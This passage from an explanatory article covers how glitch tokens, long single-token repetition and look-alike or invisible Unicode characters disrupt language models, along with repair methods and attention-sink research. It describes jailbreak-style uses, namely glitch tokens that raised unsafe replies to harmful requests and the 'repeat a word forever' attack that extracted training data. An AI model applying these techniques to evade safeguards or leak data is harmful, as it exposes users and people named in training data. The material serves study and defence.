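All three tasks require the model to use the glitch token. To check that their repair did no damage, Tang and colleagues put repairable tokens into sentences of 40 to 60 tokens and asked about the ordinary words nearby instead. Three models answered 500 questions each. Accuracy was 89.4% before the repair and 89.3% after it, with six answers changing from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. This also suggests that the glitch tokens had done little to impair the models' handling of nearby words,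 because otherwise the repair should have raised accuracy.

Repair also made little difference on ordinary benchmarks. Across ten models and four benchmarks, 489 test items contained a token that GlitchPatch could replace, and replacing it changed the result on only seven. In passages of about 200 tokens, repair slightly reduced the models' prediction error on the 32 tokens after a glitch token, by 3.8%. Some of that reduction may be because a model that recognises a name can better predict what comes after it.

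A single glitch token is therefore a fairly weak distractor for most tasks that don't depend on it, though safety may be an exception. Tang and colleagues inserted random glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them. Repairing the tokens reduced this to 6.1%. Some models answer some harmful requests whatever tokens they contain, so the drop is again more informative than the starting figure.

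Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), much the same team, had already reported a far higher rate in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, a USENIX Security conference paper. They deliberately exploited glitch tokens and found unsafe replies in 96.36% of cases on average. The choice of token and the way an attacker uses it evidently matter a great deal. The tokens also caused unsafe output across model families with different tokenisers. A badly learned embedding cannot easily explain that, because another tokeniser will often split the same string into different tokens. The odd appearance of the text may be part of the cause.

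### Repairs inside the model

Fan and colleagues tried to repair five small models by training them further on the strings they got wrong, and found that this could damage other abilities. Gemma-2B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 10.99% to 2.67%. Researchers have therefore looked for repairs that act only when a glitch token is present.

GlitchProber corrects the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Zhang and colleagues compared these activations for glitch tokens and normal tokens in Llama-2-7B and found that they differed most in layers 19 to 31, near the output. A disturbance that starts with one embedding apparently grows as it passes through the model.

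Their method first looks for neurons (single numbers within the MLP) that are active for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens, and others that are inactive for all of them. When the model reads a known glitch token, the program strengthens the first group, *N*↑, and weakens the second, *N*↓:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + \beta \;\; (i \in N^{\uparrow}), \qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i / \alpha \;\; (i \in N^{\downarrow})$$

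Here *aᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, and the program sets *β* and *α* from the average gap between glitch and normal tokens. It does this only in layers 19 to 28, because changes in the last layers made the repair less effective. The correction makes a glitch token look more like a typical normal token, but it adds no information about what the string is or how to spell it. That may be why the method repaired fewer tokens than later methods did.

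GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes a glitch token's entry in the embedding table. It mixes the token's embedding with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens, trying different proportions and keeping a mixture only if the model then behaves better. This needs no training and adds no delay afterwards. In a model with tied embeddings, however, the edit also changes how likely the model is to output the token.

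GlitchCleaner adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the MLPs in the later layers. It uses low-rank adaptation, a common way of training a model cheaply, in which the original weight matrix *W* stays fixed and the program trains only two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

$$W' = W + \lambda \cdot \frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

The rank *r*, which sets how thin the matrices are, and the scaling factor *α* are both 4. The switch *λ* is 1 when the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other inputs go through the original model. The adapter adds less than 0.1% to the number of parameters. Unlike GlitchProber, it is trained on the correct answers, so it can learn how individual strings are spelled.

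Fan and colleagues reported that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average, against 50.08% for GlitchProber. These figures come only from the repeating test, and the researchers trained the adapter on the same tokens and prompt wording that the test used. A high score therefore shows that the adapter learned to repeat those strings when given that prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the model can use them elsewhere. The researchers trained and tested separately on spelling and counting in Llama-2-7B, and reached 94.43% and 92.45%.

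### Why deleting a merge rule breaks normal words

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Tang and colleagues looked for a repair that changes only how the text is split into tokens. If the token "rastructure" is faulty, the model could receive the same letters as two or more tokens that it handles well.

The simplest way to do this is to delete the merge rule that creates "rastructure", but the tokenizer also uses "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". In the toy word list from the first section, deleting the rule for "es" would leave the rule for "est" with nothing to join, and the end of *newest* would split into letters. Similarly, without the rule for "rastructure", Qwen3.8-27B receives "Infrastructure" as three tokens instead of one and fails a test that it used to pass. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026), which replaces under-trained tokens with specialist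 vocabulary, avoids this problem by keeping any token that other tokens depend on.

Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B at once. This repaired 40.73% of the glitch tokens, or about 12,000. It also broke 6.48% of the normal tokens, which are more than seven times as numerous, so about 14,200 tokens broke and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. Llama-3.1-8B also got worse. Deleting more rules, so that the tokens split into smaller pieces, damaged normal words even more.

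### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch keeps all the merge rules. The tokeniser splits the text as usual, and a program then replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" remains one token, because the program replaces "rastructure" only where it is a separate token.

The program chooses a replacement for each glitch token once, before anyone uses the model. It treats the positions between the bytes of the token's string as points on a line, and links two points wherever a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Every route from the start to the end is a possible split. For example, if "ra" and "structure" are both normal tokens, they form one route through "rastructure". The routes can use any normal token in the vocabulary, including ones that the tokeniser would never have produced while building that string.

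There may be many routes, so the program first ranks them cheaply. It uses three extra prompts to measure how often the model fails on each piece and on each neighbouring pair, and prefers routes with few failures and few tokens. The best eight go on to fuller tests. A split must pass one repeating, one spelling and one counting test, and then gets a score from twelve more prompts:

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

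*N*fix is the number of prompts that the model failed with the original token and now passes. *m*₊ is the number that it passed with the original token, and *N*reg is the number of those that it now fails. Δ is the number of added tokens, which may not exceed eight. The score must be above 0.05.

Suppose the model passes three of the twelve prompts when "rastructure" is one token. A two-token split that passes all twelve scores 9/12 minus a tiny length penalty, or about 0.75. Another two-token split passes ten prompts but fails one of the three that the original passed. It scores 8/12 − 2 × 1/3 − 0.0025, which is just below zero, so the program rejects it even though it passes far more prompts than the original. The formula is deliberately weighted against splits that break prompts the model already passed. The winning split must then pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, the program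 keeps the original token and does not try the runner-up.

### How well the repairs work

GlitchPatch repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average across the ten models, and between 80.50% and 91.04% in each. No normal token became a glitch token, but this follows from the design, since the program never replaces a normal token. Tang and colleagues ran the rival methods on the same tokens:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Mean accuracy on the three tasks | Unsafe replies | Added delay |
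|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | nothing | none | 45.2% | 23.4% | none |
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.63% | 46.8% | 21.2% | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.39% | 51.9% | 8.8% | none |
| GlitchCleaner | added adapter | 70.73% | 57.9% | 15.6% | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | input split | 85.10% | 67.8% | 6.1% | under 0.1% |

The rival methods do worse here than in their own papers, where GlitchProber repaired 50.06% of tokens and GlitchCleaner 86.88%. The two extra tests don't explain the gap, because GlitchProber still repaired only 22.9% and GlitchCleaner 68.3% when Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that failed the repeating test. Newer models, different prompts and the way Tang and colleagues set up the rival methods could all contribute. Measurements of speed disagree even more. Fan and colleagues found that a simple version of GlitchProber slowed Llama-2-7B from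 66 tokens a second to 12, while the table shows a delay of 9%. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of the differences between them, although each comparison comes from researchers with their own method to promote.

Choosing a split for each token accounts for much of GlitchPatch's success. When Tang and colleagues instead split every glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B into the two pieces that the tokeniser had merged to make it, they repaired only 41.86%. Splitting every token into single bytes, with no limit on length, repaired 51.29%. GlitchPatch's full selection procedure repaired 73.82% when it was restricted to pieces from each token's own merge history, and 87.50% when it could use the whole vocabulary.

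In the same model, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens, or 5%, have no usable replacement. These are mostly single bytes and other short units. A single byte cannot be split into smaller pieces, so the program has nothing to replace it with. Longer tokens can be split in many ways, and the repair rate rises with the number of available splits, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three splits to 98.7% for tokens with more than fifty.

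Another 7.5% of the glitch tokens have at least one possible split but stay broken. For most of these, even the best split did not improve results enough to reach the required score. In about 0.1% of cases, the model failed all twelve prompts with the original token. Calculating the score would then mean dividing by zero, so the program leaves some of the tokens that the model handles worst unchanged. Some of the prompts, such as saying which of two strings is longer, are easy to pass by luck. Still, nearly all the glitch tokens with a possible replacement were usable in at least one way, and few seem to be as broken as " SolidGoldMagikarp" once was.

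GlitchPatch's replacements apply to one version of one model, so a developer who trains the model further has to search for them again. The search took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors, depending on the model. The method also requires control over the tokens that enter the model, which the company running it has. A customer who can only send text can sometimes get the same effect by changing the text, as with the space in "fort awesome", but only where the exact spelling does not matter.

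## Why long repetition makes a model lose its instruction

Ordinary words can also distract a model from its instruction if they are repeated often enough. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) to repeat the word "poem" forever. It wrote the word several hundred times, then began producing unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some of it reproduced training data word for word, including a person's email signature with contact details. The researchers spent $200 on requests and collected more than 10,000 passages of training data.

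The model stopped repeating "poem", an easy task, before it leaked any data. A language model's output is added to its input before it generates each new token, so by then nearly all of the model's input was "poem". Nasr and colleagues measured the change in a related model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, because its token probabilities are available. After about 250 repeats, the chance that it would write the word again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%.

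This happened only with words that are a single token. When a word took two or three tokens, the chance of another repeat stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. The effect also varied widely among single-token words. "Company" led ChatGPT to emit training data 164 times as often as "know" did.

Nasr and colleagues guessed that a long repetition has a similar effect to the marker that separates documents in pre-training. Developers join many documents end to end with this marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before it. In LLaMA 7B, an open model that also drifts, the researchers found that the last layer's attention queries for the repeated tokens came to resemble the query for the token that opens every text.

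### How a long run dilutes attention

A simpler explanation is that the repeated tokens crowd out the instruction. Suppose the instruction has *k* tokens and the run has *n*, and an attention head gives each instruction token a score that is higher by *s* than the score of a repeated token. If the repeated tokens score 0, they contribute *n* to the softmax denominator and the instruction contributes *k* times *eˢ*. The instruction's share of the attention is therefore:

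$$\text{share} = \frac{k e^{s}}{k e^{s} + n}$$

For an instruction of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Score advantage *s* | 100 repeats | 1,000 repeats | 10,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 60% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 75% | 23% |

To keep half of the attention, the instruction needs an advantage of ln(*n*/*k*), which is 3.9 for 1,000 repeats and 6.2 for 10,000. Each doubling of the run raises the required advantage by only 0.7, but if the advantage has an upper limit, a long enough run will outweigh the instruction.

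The formula also predicts that as the run grows, each repeated token gets less attention while the run as a whole gets more. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) found this pattern in the tested models that read text from left to right, as chat models do. In a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, the run's total share of attention did not grow.

Wang's other results show that attention shares alone reveal little about the output. Wang repeated a noun up to 30 times, began a new sentence, and measured the probability of the same noun in that sentence. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability rose to 22% after three copies and fell to 6.5% after thirty. All 13 models showed some decline from the peak for a typical word. When Wang instead measured the probability directly after the repeated nouns, it rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around twenty. More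 copies therefore drew more total attention to the noun but still made it less likely one sentence later.

The formula describes one head in one layer, with a single score for all instruction tokens. A real model has many heads with different scores, and some may give the run little or no attention. Earlier layers may also have copied information from the instruction into the states of other tokens, so a small share of direct attention may be enough for the model to follow the instruction.

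The biggest problem for the dilution explanation is that the model kept repeating longer words without trouble. A three-token word repeated 1,000 times adds 3,000 tokens, which should dilute the instruction more than 1,000 copies of "poem" do. Filler that does not repeat should also dilute the instruction. Dilution probably contributes to the drift, but it does not explain why a run of one identical token is special.

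### How the first token becomes an attention sink

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to attention sinks, which are tokens that take up spare attention and add little to the result. The sink is usually the first token. This helps models write fluently, but it requires them to identify which token is first.

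In LLaMA-2-7B, the model that Yona and colleagues examined most closely, this takes three steps:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads give a token a low score for attending to itself, so each token mostly attends to others. A token can only attend to itself and to earlier tokens, however, so the first one has to attend to itself. Its state after this layer is different enough that a single neuron can separate first tokens from all others.
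2. In the second layer, two neurons respond to this mark and add very large numbers to the first token's state. The researchers call them sink neurons.
3. In later layers, heads give the enlarged state a large share of their attention.

The first layer identifies the first token indirectly, by detecting that it has no tokens different from itself to attend to. In ordinary text, this is true only of the first token. In a long run of "poem", it is almost true of every token near the end, so the layer marks those tokens as well. The same two neurons then enlarge their states, and later layers attend to each of them as if it were the start of a text.

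### Why a long run resembles a single token

Yona and colleagues also proved that if *n* copies of a token *x* follow a fixed prefix of *k* tokens, such as an instruction, then as *n* grows without limit, the final state of the last copy converges to the state *x* would have if it were the only token in the input.

The theorem requires the prefix to stay the same length while the run grows. The model's position encoding, which marks each token's position, must be bounded and act on the queries and keys but not the values. Rotary position embedding, the method used in all the models studied, meets these conditions. Each layer must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a fixed limit on how much it can magnify a small difference in its input.

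The proof for one layer is short. Write *v* for the value of the repeated token, *vⱼ* for the values of the prefix tokens and *αⱼ* for the attention that the last copy gives them. All the remaining attention goes to copies of *x*, so it returns *v*. A lone *x* would return exactly *v*, and the difference between the two outputs is:

$$\left\lVert \sum_{j \le k}\alpha_j v_j + \Big(1-\sum_{j \le k}\alpha_j\Big)v - v \right\rVert \;\le\; 2r\sum_{j \le k}\alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

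Here *r* is the length of the longest value vector, and *δ* depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. The last step uses the dilution argument again, since the prefix's share of the attention shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The layer's MLP can magnify the remaining difference by at most a fixed factor, and the researchers extend the result to many layers by induction.

Dilution reduces the instruction's influence until it hardly counts. Because the repeated tokens have identical values, the attention output is then the same as for a lone token. The model predicts whatever might follow a text that starts with "poem", which fits the drift into unrelated writing. With a two-token word, the last token still attends to two different values, so its output does not become that of a lone token. That would explain why longer words were stable, although the theorem covers only repetitions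 of a single token.

The theorem's bound is too loose to predict how many repeats this takes. If *δ* were 10 and the prefix had 20 tokens, the bound on the prefix's share would stay above 100% until the run exceeded 440,000 tokens. In measurements on LLaMA-2, the first attention layer's output for repeated words such as "cat" and "the" came close to its output for the token alone within 500 repeats. Creating a sink took 450 repeats in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Repeating some tokens, such as "dust", did not create a sink in LLaMA-2, and the researchers do not know why.

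### Switching the neurons off

To test whether the sink neurons cause the enlarged states, Yona and colleagues found the neurons that added most to the first token's state and set their output to zero. The states of the first token and the repeated tokens both shrank sharply. The same test worked in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral, each of which has one or two such neurons in an early layer. This is good causal evidence that first tokens and repeated tokens share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that the mechanism causes the drift, because the test measured the size of the states and not what the model wrote.

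Yona and colleagues also found that the effect doesn't require exact repetition. In LLaMA-2, different heads in the first layer handle different groups of tokens. A sequence of different tokens from one group can leave that group's head with too little contrast, and the model then marks those tokens as first tokens too. They did not measure how often such sequences make the output drift.

This matters for defences that look only for repeated words. 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that after the 2023 findings, ChatGPT began flagging requests to repeat a word forever. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' own summary of those findings for general readers, had already warned that such a filter would block one exploit but leave the underlying weakness in place.

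Yona and colleagues' patch acts on a sink neuron. While the model reads the prompt, the patch records the neuron's value at the second token, which is normally an ordinary token, and copies that value to every later position. It also copies the value to each token the model generates. The first token remains a sink, but no other token can become one through that neuron.

To look for side effects, they ran three patched models on five standard benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points:

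| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The researchers call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the two LLaMA models, apart from the TruthfulQA result for LLaMA-1. Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five tests, which looks more like a small real decline than chance. The paper gives examples of patched models that keep repeating the word, but it does not report how often models drifted before and after the patch. The patch also does not address dilution, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully remove the weakness.

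### Testing the explanation in other models

Of the models that Yona and colleagues studied, only LLaMA-2 had a first attention layer that behaved in exactly this way. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested a more general version of the idea in five models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They suggest that a first token is distinctive because its attention output contains only its own value.

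In one experiment, they took ordinary Wikipedia text and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. They counted a head as treating a position as a sink if later tokens gave that position more than 30% of their attention on average:

| Model | Heads with a sink at token 16, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 47% |
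| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15% |

In most of the models, an ordinary token in the middle of a text became a sink simply because it could not mix in other values. Changing the position encoding of the first token's key had little effect on the sink there. This fits the theorem, which holds for any bounded encoding of queries and keys.

Kiya and colleagues then gave the models runs of 64 identical tokens with no prefix or start marker. In Llama-3.2-3B, every token in the run developed the very large activations typical of a first token. No single position became a sink by their measure, because attention was spread over the whole run. When they put one different token near the start, the large activations appeared up to that token and subsided after it. The effect was weaker and less regular in Mistral and Pythia.

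So 64 tokens are enough when there is no prefix. Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of repeats, probably because the repeats had to outweigh the text before them.

The result also suggests why 500 closing brackets under Claire's signature are less of a threat than 500 "poem"s at the end of a reply. ChatGPT had to choose its next word immediately after the last "poem". When a model starts to translate the email, the chat template has already added other tokens after the brackets, so the model's state is no longer a copy of a bracket's state. The tokeniser may also shorten the run by merging several brackets into one token. But if the run is long enough to activate the sink neurons, the brackets could still draw attention away from the sentences about Thursday and the contract.

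### Newer designs for attention

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. The specific neurons in LLaMA-2 are unlikely to be a guide to current models, since sinks form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces GPT-2's sink to several parts working together, including the way its first layer processes position, and notes that models lacking any one of these parts still develop sinks. According to *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), Llama's sink is at full strength by the first layer measured, while Gemma's forms early and grows later. Qwen3.6 repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states from layer to layer.

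Some developers now give heads another place to put spare attention. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learned number *b* for each head, which adds a term to the softmax denominator. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes the weight for a token with score *xᵢ* as:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j} + e^{b}}$$

The attention weights on the tokens can now sum to less than one. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the remaining weight, so a head can attend to no token at all.

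This changes the theorem, because its proof needs weights that sum to one. Suppose *b* is 0 and every copy of a word scores 0. A single copy then gets half the weight and passes on half its value, while a run of 1,000 copies passes on 99.9%. So the first layer can distinguish a long run from a single copy, but it still cannot easily distinguish 1,000 copies from 2,000. The extra term also does not restore the instruction's share of the attention.

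A learned sink may not completely replace the old one either. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports a trial of the gpt-oss method. The learned sink took over in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left the method out of their final attention design.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses another approach, gated attention. Each head's output is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, so a head with nothing to contribute can close its gate instead of sending attention to the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) groups gating with learned attention biases as explicit replacements for the sink that models otherwise develop by themselves.

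A gate does not change the softmax weights, so dilution stays the same. In the first layer, the gate depends only on the current token, so a single "poem" and the thousandth "poem" get the same gate values. The convergence argument should therefore still apply to gated models. They may avoid the enlarged states and the misplaced attention they cause, but they can still lose the instruction. A direct test is needed to determine whether gpt-oss or gated models drift less on long runs.

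In *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes gpt-oss-120b getting stuck repeating itself. In 2023 ChatGPT had the opposite problem, when it stopped repeating itself although it was supposed to continue. An endless loop can start from a prompt with no repetition in it, so reports of such loops provide little evidence about whether repeated input distracts a model.

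### Losing count of a run

Current models still have trouble with long runs. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs of one letter they often stopped early or wrote far too much. Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 *b*'s.

This differs from the drift that Nasr and colleagues saw. A model that writes *b* nearly 80,000 times is still copying the right letter, and its only error is failing to stop at the right point. Transformers usually copy by matching the last few tokens they wrote to the same tokens in the source, then writing the token that comes next there. This identifies a single place in random text, but every place in a run of *b*'s matches, so the model has to track its position some other way.

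Guo and colleagues proved that some models cannot stop a long repetition at the right point. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a running total can stop changing when the amounts added are too small. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,001, which it rounds back to 1,000. When a model adds up the contributions of identical tokens, one more token eventually leaves every total unchanged, so the next prediction stays the same too. If the model writes the last *b* correctly, it then has to write another, because its calculation is the same as before.

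The proof covers models whose only information about position is an adjustment to the attention scores that becomes constant beyond some distance, and it assumes that the computer adds the terms one at a time, from left to right. It does not cover rotary embeddings, which most current models use. The researchers trained small models with these and other standard encodings on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, every model exactly copied fewer than 26% of the strings of one repeated letter, so limited precision may not fully explain the failures.

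Their remedy encodes position in the values by rotating each value by an amount that depends on its position. A token's distance from the start marker can then be recovered as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. At distance 300, the remainders are 0, 6, 3 and 1, and no other distance below 5,005 (the product of the four divisors) gives the same four. Yona and colleagues' theorem does not cover encodings of this kind, because it assumes that the values do not depend on position.

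A two-layer model built this way copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters correctly and averaged at least 98% on longer ones up to 5,000. Just beyond 5,005, where the remainders start to repeat, its accuracy fell sharply on random and partly repetitive strings. When Guo and colleagues moved the same rotations to the queries and keys, the model copied none of the 2,000-letter strings exactly. On strings of one repeated letter, it wrote every letter correctly but then failed to stop. These models only copied strings, so it is unclear whether rotated values would work in a general language model, where the values also have to carry meaning.

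## Unusual characters and unusual ways of splitting text

Unlike a row of 500 brackets, some distractors look like ordinary text or are invisible. Computers store text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Two strings can look identical on a screen but consist of different code points, and the tokeniser works only from the code points.

Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, are one cause. *Data interference* (2025) describes them as characters that readers can hardly tell apart but that have different code points. For example, the Latin "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" is U+0430. Accented letters can often be encoded in two ways. The letter "é" can be a single code point or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. Unicode also has more than a dozen kinds of space.

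Some characters are invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and 130 had no visible effect in any of them. Some of the 130 may show up in other programs.

### From code points to bytes to tokens

Most current tokenisers start from bytes, usually in the UTF-8 encoding, which stores each code point as one to four bytes. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and the zero-width space (U+200B) three. The start of the first byte gives the length of the character, and each later byte carries six bits of its number. The zero-width space's number is 0010 000000 001011 in binary. UTF-8 puts these bits into the pattern 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx, which gives 11100010 10000000 10001011, or E2 80 8B in hexadecimal.

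Here are three versions of "contract" from Claire's email, with splits that a tokeniser might produce:

| Version | Code points | Bytes | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Latin letters | 8 | 8 | contract |
| Cyrillic "а" | 8 | 9 (D0 B0 in place of 61) | contr, а, ct |
| Zero-width space in the middle | 9 | 11 (E2 80 8B added) | cont, zero-width space, ract |

A different byte in the middle blocks every merge that would cross it, so the model receives fragments.

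Splitting text into more fragments also uses up more of a model's token limit. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) scored texts with a limit of 512 tokens, which truncated 5.2% of clean texts, 87.3% of those full of look-alike letters and 99.4% of those full of zero-width spaces. A system with a tight limit could lose an instruction at the end of a text this way.

### How much the disguises harm

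In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenisers, then gave them easy questions in altered forms. Decorative Unicode letters, such as circled ones, did the most damage, cutting accuracy by an average of 53% relative to plain text. These models only complete text and were not trained to follow instructions. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that chat models can recognise many look-alike characters, but that most of the popular ones could not identify one version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

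Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested a much heavier disguise, meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They added invisible characters called variation selectors after every character of school mathematics problems, drawing at random from all 256 that exist:

| Model | Clean | One after each character | Three after each character |
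|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 94.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% |

The selectors break words into single characters and also add noise. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave models the clean problems with each character as its own token. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of them. Without reasoning, it had lost 51 points when one selector followed each character. Splitting therefore explains under 3 of those points, and the added characters explain most of the rest.

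The selectors also made irrelevant text more harmful. Without them, adding a long, useless introduction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy only from 94.1% to 93.2%. When a selector followed each character of both the introduction and the problem, adding the introduction lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%. For problems with selectors but no introduction, telling the model to remove the noise raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

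### Canonical and non-canonical tokenisation

The single-character test used a non-canonical tokenisation, meaning any split of a text other than its canonical one. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of a vocabulary with all single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenisation of "revolution" is one token. To count all the possible splits, let *N*(*j*) be the number of ways to split the first *j* letters:

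$$N(j) = \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ x_{i:j}\in V}} N(i), \qquad N(0)=1$$

The sum is over every starting point *i* for which the text from *i* to *j* is a single token in the vocabulary *V*. For "revolution", this gives nine possible splits. The pieces "re", "ol" and "ution" can each stay whole or be split into letters, which gives eight combinations, and the whole word as a single token is the ninth. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

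Non-canonical splits occur when developers change a tokeniser after training, or when a repair such as GlitchPatch replaces a glitch token.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested how well three instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to answer requests, cope with such splits. They compared scores on 20 benchmarks, almost entirely in English. The table shows the average share of its canonical score that each model kept:

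| Model | Random finer split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

This is considerable tolerance, since the models had hardly ever seen such splits in training, but it is far from complete. Llama, at 87.7%, lost about an eighth of its score although the text had not changed. Results also varied by task. Under random splits, Qwen lost 0.8 points on one reading test and 16.8 on a test of what pronouns refer to.

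A non-canonical split can even improve accuracy. Llama's tokeniser groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which lines up the thousands and millions. Grouping this way raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

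Zheng and colleagues traced the tolerance to instruction tuning. Models without this tuning often understood the text but replied in garbled words such as "haviin". Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions could both repeat over 90% of unusually split words correctly, but they did little better than guessing when asked to tell real misspellings from correctly spelled words in unusual tokens. The models seem to treat the unusual split as bad spelling. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the user spells.

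The boundary between messages can affect how a model replies to split-up requests. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on requests and answers in a chat template, 79% of the words in its replies to split-up requests were common English words. When they joined the same requests and answers without a template, the figure was 7%.

### Why tolerance differs between languages

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated this kind of test in 27 languages. When the text was split at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its score on average, about twice its loss in Zheng and colleagues' tests, though the benchmarks differ. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0% for Llama, 16.1% for Qwen and 20.9% for Gemma.

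Finer splits make the input longer, which could itself cause harm, but length is evidently not the whole explanation. Ghosh and Jyothi also tried splits within 5% of the canonical length. With the slightly longer ones, accuracy on science questions fell from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and rose slightly in French.

Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences to how finely the tokeniser already splits a language. Languages with more tokens per word tend to lose more. But Qwen's tokeniser already splits Telugu nearly into single characters, so moving to single characters lowered its score on science questions by only 0.7 points, while Gemma, which has longer Telugu tokens, lost 8.9 points. The main comparison left out Telugu and several similar languages for this reason. The harm therefore also depends on how far the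 new split departs from the model's usual one. Ghosh and Jyothi did not separate these factors from the amount of training text in each language.

### Tokens that contain part of a character

Byte-pair encoding can merge bytes across the boundary between two characters. The resulting tokens contain stray bytes that mean nothing until a neighbouring token completes them. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls these "incomplete tokens" and reports 1,224 of them in Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000.

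One of their examples is "ट能", a Hindi letter followed by a Chinese character:

| | ट | 能 |
|---|---|---|
| Code point | U+091F | U+80FD |
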